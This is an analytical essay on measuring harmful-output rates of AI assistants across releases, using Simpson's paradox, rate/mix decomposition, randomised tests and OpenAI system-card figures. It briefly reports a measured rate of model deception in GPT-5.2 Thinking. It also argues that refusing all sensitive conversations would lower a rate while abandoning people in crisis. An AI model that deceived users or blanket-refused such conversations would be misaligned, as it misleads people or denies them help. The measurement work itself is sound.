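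A ranking can also depend on how the analyst averages, even if both models have the same mix of conversation lengths. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem in the training of language models. It compares the ratio of two totals with the average of separate ratios, and shows that the two are equal if every denominator is the same or every ratio is the same. For an assistant, the ratio of totals is all harmful turns divided by all turns, and the average of ratios is the mean share of harmful turns across conversations.

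In the next example, half of each model's conversations have two turns and half have 18. All rates are per 100,000.

| Model | Rate in two-turn conversations | Rate in 18-turn conversations | Harmful turns / all turns | Mean across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 19 | 55 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

Model A looks safer when every turn counts equally, because 90% of turns are in long conversations, but Model B looks safer when every conversation counts equally. Labelling one random turn per conversation, without weighting by length, estimates the rate that counts conversations equally (the last column), not the rate per turn.

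### Reversals produced by measurement error

An apparent reversal in a sample may be due to chance. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) looked for Simpson's paradox in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In one example, people with less confidence in the press were slightly less likely overall to say that premarital sex was "not wrong at all", but slightly more likely to say so within each political group. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so another random sample could easily have shown the opposite.

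Larger samples don't always prevent this. Suppose the new model has the same conditional rates as the old one, but sensitive use has doubled. In large enough samples, the overall rate would clearly rise from 19.9 to 29.8. Each measured conditional rate would still be slightly lower for the new model about half the time, so with two contexts, about a quarter of comparisons would appear to show a reversal. With five contexts, about one in 32 would. The apparent improvements would be tiny, so an analyst should report their size and uncertainty as well as their direction.

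In a reversal, the new model has a lower harmful-output rate in each context and a higher rate overall. The analyst can test each of these claims separately with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and report a reversal only if every test succeeds. The chance of a false report is then at most 5%, without any correction for the number of tests, because if there is no reversal, at least one claim is false, and the test of that claim succeeds at most 5% of the time. If the sample includes several outputs from the same user, each test should use standard errors clustered by user.

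This test needs a lot of data when harm is rare. The analyst needs about 28,000 labelled sensitive outputs from each model for an 80% chance of confirming that the invented model's sensitive rate fell from 1,000 to 800. For the same chance of confirming the fall from 10 to 8 in ordinary use, the analyst needs about 2.8 million ordinary outputs from each model. Confirming the rise in the overall rate takes about 1.7 million outputs from a uniform sample of each model's traffic. With these sample sizes, the chance that all three tests succeed is below 80%. In uniform samples of 100,000 outputs from each model, each of the three differences has only about a 70% chance of being in the right direction.

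The Covid-19 data fail this strict test. Among people over 80, the difference between 13.2% and 14.8% could easily be due to chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.11), and 85 Italian cases without a death are almost no evidence about teenagers. But the data are good evidence for the weaker claim that Italian patients had a lower fatality rate on average than Chinese patients of the same age. At the Chinese rates for each age group, Italy would have had about 446 deaths instead of 357, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. Testing the weaker claim takes much less data because the test combines evidence from all the age groups.

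Judge errors can also create a false reversal, however large the sample. If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both models in every context, the flagged rates show a reversal exactly when the true rates do, apart from sampling error. This isn't guaranteed if the judge's false-positive rate is higher in sensitive use. Suppose the judge has the error rates from the earlier example, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless outputs in sensitive use and 0.1% in ordinary use. A different successor has half the old model's harmful-output rate in each context, while sensitive use doubles to 2%.

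| Context | Old: true rate | New: true rate | Old: flagged rate | New: flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | 109 | 104 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 500 | 1,890 | 1,445 |
| All use | 19.9 | 14.9 | 126.8 | 131.3 |

The new model is less harmful in both contexts and overall, but its flagged rate is lower in each context and higher overall. The judge makes more false flags in sensitive use, so the overall flagged rate rises when sensitive use grows, even though the true rate falls. The analyst should therefore correct the judge's rates in each context before reporting a reversal.

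## How much of a change in the overall rate comes from the model, and how much from its use?

An analyst can split the change in the overall rate into a rate effect, caused by changes in the rates within each context, and a mix effect, caused by changes in each context's share of use. The invented model's successor has an overall rate 3.94 per 100,000 higher, which the usual method splits into a rate effect of −4.97 and a mix effect of +8.91. OpenAI's published figures suggest that something similar happened with sexual content when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, but they don't rule out other explanations.

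### Splitting the difference

The change in the overall rate is

R(new) − R(old) = Σ w_new(c) × r_new(c) − Σ w_old(c) × r_old(c)

The old model would have had the rate Σ w_new(c) × r_old(c) under the new mix. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back gives

R(new) − R(old) = Σ w_new(c) × (r_new(c) − r_old(c)) + Σ (w_new(c) − w_old(c)) × r_old(c)

The first sum is the rate effect and the second is the mix effect. In the example, sensitive use grew from 1% to 2% and both conditional rates fell by a fifth. The rate effect is 0.98 × (8 − 10) + 0.02 × (800 − 1,000), or −5.96. The mix effect is −0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or +9.90.

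The analyst could equally well start from the new model's rate under the old mix, which is 15.92. The rate effect is then −3.98 and the mix effect +7.92. Each effect differs by 1.98 between the two versions because the new model's lower rates also apply to the additional sensitive use. This version includes that reduction in the mix effect, while the other includes it in the rate effect.

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a symmetric version that divides the saving equally:

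Rate effect = Σ ½ × (w_old(c) + w_new(c)) × (r_new(c) − r_old(c))

Mix effect = Σ (w_new(c) − w_old(c)) × ½ × (r_old(c) + r_new(c))

| Version | Rate effect | Mix effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix, old rates | −5.96 | +9.90 | +3.94 |
| Old mix, new rates | −3.98 | +7.92 | +3.94 |
| Kitagawa's averages | −4.97 | +8.91 | +3.94 |

Kitagawa's version is a sensible default because swapping the two models changes only the signs. Sometimes another version fits the order of events better. If a developer replaces the old model overnight and people change their habits over the following months, the overall rate first falls from 19.9 to 15.92 and then rises to 23.84, which is the split in the second row.

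The choice matters less when rates are measured often. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* splits the change in an average at each moment, and over a short interval the part that both effects share is very small. A developer with reliable weekly rates could add up the weekly splits. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors, which for an assistant might be topic, product and conversation length.

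The manual also warns against confusing this calculation with regression. Race may strongly predict who is poor, yet explain little of a change in the poverty rate if the racial mix stayed nearly the same. Similarly, crisis conversations could be the riskiest context but contribute nothing to the mix effect if their share didn't change.

One effect can be estimated much more precisely than the other. With uniform samples of 100,000 outputs from each invented model, Kitagawa's rate effect of −4.97 has a standard error of about 7.0, while the mix effect of +8.91 has a standard error of about 1.9. The rate effect depends on small differences between rates estimated from few harmful outputs, whereas the growth of sensitive use is easy to measure. A developer might therefore know that use has become riskier long before knowing whether the model has improved.

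### Standardised rates

A standardised rate is the overall rate a model would have under a stated, fixed context mix:

R(standardised) = Σ w_fixed(c) × r(c)

When two models have different standardised rates under the same mix, the difference must come from their conditional rates. The rate effect is this difference, and Kitagawa's version fixes the mix at the average of the old and new mixes.

| Fixed mix | Old model | Successor | Difference |
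|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sensitive | 19.9 | 15.9 | −4.0 |
| 2% sensitive | 29.8 | 23.8 | −6.0 |
| 50% sensitive | 505 | 404 | −101 |

The successor's rate is 20% lower in every row because both of its conditional rates fell by 20%. When the conditional rates change by different proportions, which model looks better can depend on the mix. In the earlier example of masking, where the new rates were 4 and 1,300, the new model looked better when 1% of use was sensitive. At 2%, its standardised rate is 29.9, slightly above the old model's 29.8. A standardised rate therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the mix.

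Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat test gives standardised rates under a fixed public mix. Within each category, they ranked five OpenAI models by these rates and again by live rates. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The fixed mix therefore preserved some of the differences between models, but the two rankings often differed. Differences in use, chance and WildChat's age could each explain part of the disagreement.

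### How the choice of contexts changes the split

If use shifts within a context, the analyst counts the resulting change in the harmful-output rate as a rate effect. The table shows the results of applying Kitagawa's version of the decomposition to the invented models under the three divisions of use from the previous section.

| Division of use | Rate effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sensitive | −4.97 | +8.91 |
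| Ordinary, distress, crisis | −0.47 | +4.41 |
| Ordinary, and early and late turns of distress and crisis | −4.97 | +8.91 |

With three contexts, the successor's higher rates in distress and crisis offset most of its improvement in ordinary use. The first and last rows match only because every rate falls by exactly 20% in both divisions.

It is debatable whether the successor's extra late turns belong to "use", because the split shows where the change occurred but not what caused it. If people stay longer because the new model encourages them to, the model caused the shift, but the calculation still counts it in the mix effect.

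### Sexual content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Deployment simulation treats each prefix as its own context, so it doesn't require a choice of classes. If two models answer the same prefixes, the difference between their rates is a rate effect. If one model answers two sets of prefixes, the difference between its rates on the two sets is a prefix effect, the nearest available substitute for a mix effect.

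Williams and colleagues list a pair of simulated rates for each category and each change of model. For the change to GPT-5.4, they confirm that the second figure is the new model's rate on the old model's prefixes. They don't define the first figure, but it is probably the old model's simulated rate on its own prefixes. It can't be the forecast made before the old model's release, because GPT-5.1's forecast for sexual content was 65.0 per 100,000, and the first figure is 56.2 in the pair where GPT-5.1 is the old model.

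On this reading, the published figures give the following split for the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | 5.1 on 5.1's prefixes | 5.2 on 5.1's prefixes | 5.2 on 5.2's prefixes | Rate effect | Prefix effect | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 56.2 | 37.8 | 100.3 | −18.4 | +62.5 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 14.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 | −8.6 | +20.0 | 19.7 → 24.9 |
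| Harassment | 34.2 | 29.2 | 37.6 | −5.0 | +8.4 | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| Hate | 37.9 | 27.6 | 14.3 | −10.3 | −13.3 | 38.0 → 17.8 |

For sexual content, GPT-5.2's rate was a third lower than GPT-5.1's on the same prefixes, yet the live rate rose by two-thirds. The simulated rates for each model on its own prefixes were close to the live ones, 6% too high for GPT-5.1 and 13% too high for GPT-5.2. If each simulated run contained about 200,000 replies, the 95% interval for the fall on the same prefixes is roughly 10% to 50%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

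GPT-5.2 also does better than GPT-5.1 on hard test prompts, another fixed set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports disallowed sexual content in 6.6% of GPT-5.1's replies to such prompts and 3.9% of GPT-5.2's. Other editions of the test show a smaller fall, from 7.3% to 6.0% in the figures OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.2, and from 6.7% to 6.0% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

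Violent wrongdoing shows the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The live rates correspond to roughly 39 and 50 cases in samples of 200,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate of 6.2 on the older prefixes would mean only about 12 cases.

For harassment, the simulated rate on each model's own prefixes rose by 3.4, while the live rate fell by 14.4. The simulated rate was only about half the live rate for GPT-5.1 and two-thirds for GPT-5.2, so the simulation's errors are larger than the effect of changing either the model or the prefixes. For hate, the simulated rate fell between models on fixed prefixes and fell again when the prefixes changed, in line with the live rate.

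Across all nine categories with published pairs, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.1's prefixes. The live rate fell in only six of them.

### Other explanations for the figures

The simulated rates may come from different versions of the software. OpenAI had already run GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic for the system card of March 2026, and the results imply about 47 cases of sexual content per 100,000. The later paper gives 92 for the same pair of models. The two sources also disagree about which model has the higher rate of violent wrongdoing. The rate for GPT-5.4 is slightly higher than for GPT-5.2 in the card (23 against 20) but much lower in the paper (16 against 26). OpenAI warns in the card that both traffic and its measurement pipeline drift over time.

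Williams and colleagues don't say which version produced the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures. If only the middle figure for sexual content, 37.8, came from a version that halved the rate, the comparable figure would be about 75, and GPT-5.2 would have been worse than GPT-5.1 on the same prefixes. The improvement on hard prompts makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The prefix effects for GPT-5.2 are also suspiciously large. Changing the prefixes multiplied its rate of sexual content by 2.7 and its rate of violent wrongdoing by 4.2. For GPT-5.4, changing them multiplied the rate by at most about 2.5 in any of 20 categories. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, changing the prefixes lowered the simulated rate of sexual content by only 8.8 per 100,000. Either use or something else about the measurement changed unusually sharply in December 2025.

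A prefix effect can also come from the model, because a prefix includes the assistant's earlier replies. If GPT-5.2 began sexual stories more often when asked, its later turns would have started from more explicit text even if users had made the same requests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, refuses fewer requests for sexualised text, and that OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate. The simulation covered only the Thinking version. Some conversations may have begun with Instant before the user switched to Thinking, but no published figure shows how many.

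The figures don't establish a Simpson reversal. The published rates are averages over all prefixes, so GPT-5.2 could have improved on most requests for sexual content while getting worse on one type that later became common.

Running GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.2's prefixes would provide the missing rate for Kitagawa's version and show whether the improvement also holds under the newer use. Repeating all four runs on opening messages alone would remove the effect of earlier replies. All the runs would need to use the same software, because OpenAI still described its pipeline in April 2026 as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

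### What changes the context mix

The best-documented cause is routing, where software chooses which model answers. On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some questions from users on its free and low-cost Go plans to the Thinking model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could still select Thinking themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number affected in the hundreds of millions.

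The change came between the two samples that Williams and colleagues compared, since their GPT-5.1 conversations end on 9 December and their GPT-5.2 conversations begin on 11 December. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief summary that gives no method, reports that automatic routing had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Analytics Insight reports that the router had sent sensitive prompts as well as complex ones to those models. Removing it could therefore have lowered the share of sensitive prompts that the Thinking model received, or raised it if the people who deliberately chose Thinking brought riskier requests. Nobody has published the mix of prompts that the model received before and after the change.

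Routing sensitive use to a more careful model can make that model look much worse while making the product safer. Suppose a hypothetical product has a fast model that handles 90% of use and a careful model that handles 10%, and 1% of each model's use is sensitive. The fast model's harmful-output rate is 10 in ordinary use and 1,000 in sensitive use, while the careful model's rates are 8 and 500. The developer then routes all sensitive use to the careful model.

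| Overall rate, per 100,000 | Fast model | Careful model | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | 19.9 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| After routing | 10.0 | 53.1 | 14.7 |

The careful model's overall rate quadruples even though its answers don't change, so for that model the change is entirely a mix effect. For the whole product, sensitive use stays at 1% of all use and its rate falls from 950 to 500, so the same change is entirely a rate effect.

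Seasons are a plausible cause, but their effect is hard to isolate. The GPT-5.2 sample covers the December holidays and January, and the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March. Some of the week-to-week variation that Williams and colleagues found could be seasonal, but some may come from OpenAI's changes to settings. The largest shifts occurred between successive models rather than within one model's deployment.

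New features could bring in new kinds of requests. OpenAI expects this of any release, especially if users adapt to new abilities. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personalised in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) suggested that people could come to rely on it more. That is a reasonable conjecture, but neither OpenAI nor Axios measured the effect on the mix of deployment contexts.

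New users can change the mix of uses even if existing users don't change their behavior. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in 2025 to more than a billion in 2026, so roughly a fifth of its users may be new. If 3% of new users' use were sensitive, against 1% for everyone else, the sensitive share would rise to 1.4%. With the old invented model, this alone would raise the overall rate from 19.9 to 23.9. The 3% is invented, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of new and existing users.

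Retries after refusals could hide the benefit of a stricter model. Suppose an old model refuses half of all risky requests and gives a harmful answer to 10%, while a new one refuses 80% and gives a harmful answer to 8%. After each refusal, the user tries again half the time. The expected number of attempts per request is

1 / (1 − refusal rate × retry rate)

The average number of attempts per original request, each a risky turn, is 1.33 for the old model and 1.67 for the new one. Multiplying by the harmful rate per attempt gives 13.3 harmful answers per 100 original requests with either model. The new model's harmful rate per attempt is 20% lower, but 25% more attempts cancel the improvement. This example assumes that rewording a request doesn't change its chance of success. None of the published splits counts retries separately, so the size of this effect in real use is unknown.

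People may also take more risks with a model they believe is safe, for example by asking it about medication instead of calling a doctor. This is conjecture too. The rise in disempowerment potential on Claude.ai is consistent with this, but also with changes in who left ratings.

An A/B test, which randomly gives comparable groups of users different models at the same time, can separate some of these causes. New users and seasons affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference between the groups' context mixes, including any extra retries, must come from the models. The GPT-5.2 system card used traffic from A/B tests before release to estimate that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. A short test would still miss habits that take months to form and people who start using the assistant only after hearing that the new model is better.

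## Which rate should a decision rest on?

The right rate depends on what the decision can change. When a developer picks a model to answer one request, the context is fixed, so the developer should compare the models' conditional rates for that context. A release can change how often each context occurs as well as the answers, so judging a release requires the overall rate.

### Five questions about the same two models

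The table compares the invented model with its successor. The successor's conditional rates are 20% lower, but 2% of its use is sensitive, up from 1%. Rates are per 100,000 outputs. The count assumes a billion outputs a day from the old model and 1.1 billion from the successor.

| Question | Measure | Old model | Successor | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model should answer this request? | Conditional rate (ordinary / sensitive) | 10 / 1,000 | 8 / 800 | Successor |
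| Which model does better with the same use? | Standardised rate, 1% sensitive | 19.9 | 15.9 | Successor |
| How common was harm before and after the release? | Overall rate | 19.9 | 23.8 | Old model |
| How much harm is there in total? | Harmful outputs per day | 199,000 | 262,240 | Old model |
| How exposed is the group at highest risk? | Highest conditional rate | 1,000 | 800 | Successor |

A developer could be right to prefer the successor for every request even though harmful outputs became more common after its release. Whether to go back to the old model depends on why sensitive use doubled. If people would have brought the same problems to the old model, going back would raise the overall rate to 29.8. If the successor attracted the extra use, and that use would stop without it, going back would lower the rate to 19.9. The current overall rate is 23.8 in both cases, so the developer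 can't decide from that rate alone.

The count also depends on how much the assistants are used. If use doubles while the overall rate falls by a third, the number of harmful outputs rises by a third. Like the rates, the count ignores severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. In a worked example, Yu and colleagues combine failure rates with the prevalence of risky situations and the size of typical losses to estimate an annual liability of around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform.

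The highest conditional rate depends on how the analyst divides use. When use is split into distress and crisis, as earlier, the old model has the lower maximum. If crisis is split again into early and late turns, the successor does. But early and late turns are stages of a conversation, so a developer who wants to protect people in crisis should use the rate for crisis as a whole.

A router may not know whether a request is sensitive. Christensen (2014) points out in *Comment* that a choice can use only what is known at the time. For anything unknown, he recommends averaging over the possibilities, weighted by their shares in the population, which may differ from their shares in the study.

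The weights matter when neither model is better everywhere, as in the earlier example of masking, where the new model's rates were 4 and 1,300 and the old model's were 10 and 1,000. With 1% sensitive use, the new model is the better choice for a request of unknown type, but a test set with half sensitive cases would favour the old model (505 against 652). If a classifier gives each request a probability p of being sensitive, the new model is the better choice when

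4 × (1 − p) + 1,300 × p < 10 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p

This holds for p below about 2%. A router that sent requests in that range to the new model and the rest to the old one would do better than either model alone, provided the classifier's probabilities were accurate.

### When to compare within contexts

The same numbers can justify opposite choices, depending on what caused them. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979; journal version 1981) shows this with an example of 80 invented patients.

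| Patients | Treated: recovered | Untreated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Lindley and Novick advise against the treatment, even for a patient whose sex the doctor doesn't know. Treated patients did better overall only because three-quarters of them were men, who recovered more often than women whether or not they were treated.

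They then apply the same numbers to a different example. The treated patients become white plants and the untreated ones black plants, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety is now the better choice, although it has high yields less often among both tall and short plants, because white plants grow tall more often and tall plants yield more. A farmer who compared only plants of equal height would ignore this advantage. The data also can't show how much white plants would yield if something else made them grow tall.

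Lindley and Novick explained the difference through exchangeability, the judgment that a new patient or plant resembles those in the data in the relevant respect. They avoided the word "cause" because they knew of no good definition of it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) instead uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Sex has arrows to both treatment and recovery, and height lies on a path from variety to yield.

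Pearl's "back-door" rule gives two conditions for comparing within the classes of a single variable. The choice being studied must not affect the variable. Holding the variable fixed must also block every misleading path between the choice and the outcome, such as a common cause of both. If both conditions hold, the rate that would result from giving model m to everybody is

R(everybody uses m) = Σ w(c) × r_m(c)

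This is the adjustment formula from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, written in the notation for harmful outputs. It gives a standardised rate that uses the whole population's mix as its fixed mix. Lindley and Novick's example has equal numbers of men and women, so the adjusted recovery rates are 40% with treatment and 50% without it.

The rule cannot be shortened to "compare within anything that was settled before the choice", because Pearl shows that such comparisons can mislead. Suppose half of an assistant's users are technology enthusiasts, who all choose a new model, while everyone else keeps the old one. Half of each group is lonely. Both models produce 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 for lonely users and 10 for others, so each has an overall rate of 55.

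Before choosing a model, every user who was an enthusiast, lonely or both had turned on a memory feature that doesn't affect harm. Among users with the feature on, the new model's rate is 55 and the old model's is 100, because all the old model's users in this group are lonely. The two models are equally harmful, so comparing them within this group creates a false difference. Comparing models within a context helps when the context affects both the choice of model and the harm, as sex does in the medical example.

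Pearl also proves a causal version of the earlier result that a reversal requires different context mixes. If a release caused less harm in every context but more harm overall, it must have changed the mix of contexts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate about whether Pearl has correctly explained Simpson's paradox, and Christensen thinks that inferring causes is unsafe without a randomised experiment. But Lindley and Novick, Pearl and Christensen all give the same advice in the sex and plant-height examples.

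### A user's age and a dependent conversation

Two invented cases show how the advice applies to an assistant. In the first, teenagers prefer a new model, and conversations with teenagers carry more risk. In the second, similar users start similar conversations with each model, but more users become dependent on the new model because its replies are warmer. Rates are per 100,000 outputs.

| Case | Context | Old: share of use | Old: rate | New: share of use | New: rate |
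|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults | 90% | 10 | 60% | 8 |
| | Teenagers | 10% | 100 | 40% | 80 |
| | All | | 19.0 | | 36.8 |
| Dependence | Other conversations | 98% | 10 | 94% | 8 |
| | Dependent conversations | 2% | 1,000 | 6% | 800 |
| | All | | 29.8 | | 55.5 |

A model can't change its users' ages, so the age case resembles the medical example. If the two models get equal use, a quarter of all use comes from teenagers. Under that mix, the old model's standardised rate is 32.5 and the new model's is 26.0, so giving everyone the new model would reduce harm by 20%. This assumes that the two models' users of the same age don't differ in other ways that affect harm. It also assumes that the developer knows users' ages, since an age estimated from the conversation could depend on the model's replies.

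Dependence, like plant height, is affected by the choice being evaluated. The new model's rate is 20% lower in both kinds of conversation, but it makes the risky, dependent kind three times as common, so it increases total harm by 86%. Comparing only dependent conversations would leave out the harm that the new model causes by creating more of them. The conditional rates may still help a developer decide what to fix, since here the growth of dependence matters more than the quality of replies within dependent conversations.

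Whether to hold the conversation history fixed depends on the decision. If a router is choosing which model writes the next reply, the history already exists, and both models should be compared on the same one, as in deployment simulation. If the developer is choosing a model for whole conversations, that model will have written part of the history.

A developer can hand a dependent conversation to another model, much as a patient whose blood pressure turns out to be low might change treatment in the hope of making it normal. Christensen contrasts that patient with a farmer, who can't change the seed of a growing plant. Whether switching models helps depends on how well the second model can reduce the dependence. Its harmful-output rate in conversations that became dependent under its own replies doesn't measure that.

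### What a randomised test settles

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by assigning users to models at random. The two groups then start with similar ages, troubles and habits, including those nobody recorded. Large imbalances are unlikely even in small groups. If someone randomly chose 40 of Lindley and Novick's 80 patients for treatment, the chance of choosing at least 30 of the 40 men would be about 1 in 130,000.

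Comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other gives the model's total effect on those users during the test. That effect includes the replies and any change in what people ask, how long they stay and how often they retry.

The developer should measure the rate of harmful outputs per assigned user as well as per output. A model with a lower rate per output can still give each user more harmful outputs if people use it more, just as it can if their conversations are longer.

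*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) illustrates that random assignment supports causal claims only about what was assigned. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, with an assigned type of conversation. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Because the researchers assigned the type of conversation, these differences are evidence of an effect. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

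A randomised test misses people who join only after the release, and their harmful outputs can outweigh the improvement it measures. Suppose the invented successor lowers the rate among existing users from 19.9 to 15.9, with no change in their context mix. It then attracts newcomers who increase total use by a quarter. Sensitive contexts make up 5% of the newcomers' use, and their rate is 47.6, which brings the overall rate to 22.3. The rate among existing users is 20% lower than before the release, but the overall rate is 12% higher and the number of harmful outputs is 40% higher.

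Whether the newcomers are worse off depends on what they used before. If they switched from a rival assistant with a rate of 60, the two companies' combined harmful outputs fell by a fifth. If they had used no assistant, all of their harmful outputs are new, and so are any benefits they get from using one.

Users can also affect each other. Someone in the new model's group might post a prompt that draws harmful answers from both models, which would raise the old model's rate too and make the new model look better by comparison. Some effects may appear only once everybody has the new model, such as those of a forum where users share prompts that work on it. Releasing the model first in randomly chosen regions could help measure some of these effects and show who joins, but a precise estimate would require many regions.

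### Sorting a randomised test by later behaviour

After a randomised test, an analyst may want to know how the new model affected people who had personal conversations. If the model influences who has such a conversation, grouping users by whether they had one can undo the benefit of randomising. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

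Suppose each model has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are highly vulnerable and 4,000 are moderately vulnerable. With the old model, only highly vulnerable users have personal conversations. The new model leads moderately vulnerable users to have them too, which raises their chance of harm from 1% to 2%. Highly vulnerable users have a 10% chance of harm with either model, and nobody else is harmed.

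| Users | Old: harmed / all | Old: rate | New: harmed / all | New: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had personal conversations | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | 180 / 5,000 | 3.6% |
| Had none | 40 / 99,000 | 0.04% | 0 / 95,000 | 0% |
| All assigned users | 140 / 100,000 | 0.14% | 180 / 100,000 | 0.18% |

The new model looks safer in both rows, but it makes nobody safer and harms 40 more people. Both rates fall because moderately vulnerable people move from the lower-risk row to the higher-risk row. They are at more risk than the people who remain in the first row, but at less risk than those already in the second. A larger test would measure the rates more precisely, but the comparison would still be misleading.

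This is a common mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 35 (46.7%) sorted, dropped or adjusted their data by a variable that the treatment could have affected. In nine of those 35, the study's own analysis showed that the treatment had changed the variable.

The same mistake is easy to make in studies of chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or do an activity without AI. One of its hypotheses was that people in the chatbot group who saw the chatbot as more human would report greater social effects. That comparison can still be biased despite the random assignment, because people who see a chatbot as more human may already differ from those who don't.

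Sorting by facts recorded before the test avoids the problem. But Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, warn that asking people questions beforehand can change how they respond to the treatment. A questionnaire about loneliness might make people more likely to discuss it with the assistant. Using the previous month's logs carries less of this risk because users don't answer any questions, but the logs omit troubles users never mentioned.

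### Whether developers answer for their users

Developers don't choose who comes to them or in what state, which is one argument for holding them to conditional rates. An assistant that handles crises well may attract more people in crisis, which could raise its overall rate. A developer judged by that rate would have a reason to turn these people away. The developer of the invented successor could cut its overall rate from 23.8 to about 8 by refusing every sensitive conversation. People in crisis would then get no help or go elsewhere, and neither outcome would appear in the rate.

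The case for overall rates is that developers choose their products, routing, default settings and markets. Suppose a company puts the successor into a companion app where half of all use is sensitive. The conditional rates stay at 8 and 800 per 100,000, but the app's overall rate is 404, about 17 times the original product's. A company judged only by conditional rates would not be held responsible for that decision.

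Randomly assigning users to the old or new model can settle part of this dispute. If sensitive use grows equally in both groups, for example after a disaster, it would be unfair to blame the new model. If it grows more in the new model's group, the developer should answer for the added harm. The argument that developers don't choose their users is weak when a model encourages reliance, or when a company designs and markets a product for vulnerable people.

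The product's overall harmful-output rate is the fair measure for routing. In the earlier example, routing made the product safer even though the careful model's rate quadrupled.

New users who come because an assistant is good are still hard to account for. Their use adds harmful outputs, but they may be better off than with a rival assistant or no help at all. None of the five measures includes benefits, so a rise in the overall rate isn't enough to show that the release was a mistake.

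### What system cards report

OpenAI's recent system cards tend to compare models with use held fixed. The GPT-5.4 card gives failure rates on hard test prompts, and the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards compare each new model with an earlier one in simulation. These figures help show which model does better under the same use, but they can't show a rise in the overall rate like the invented successor's.

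The GPT-5.2 card came closer to measuring the effect of a release, because it used A/B test traffic to estimate how often the model was deceptive. That estimate covers one kind of behaviour before release. OpenAI's paper on deployment simulation gives live rates for 20 categories, but the categories may overlap, and calculating the number of harmful outputs from them would also require the volume of use.

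OpenAI reported only relative changes in its 2025 live-traffic figures for people in crisis. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 1,000 to 350 per 100,000 or from 10 to 3.5, and a developer or regulator might treat the two very differently.

Yu and colleagues note that in functional safety, the field of engineering concerned with dangerous equipment failures, acceptable risk is stated as a target probability of dangerous failure. A similar target for assistants would have to specify the context mix. If the limit were 20 harmful outputs per 100,000, the invented successor would meet it under the old model's mix, with a rate of 15.9, but exceed it under its own, with a rate of 23.8.
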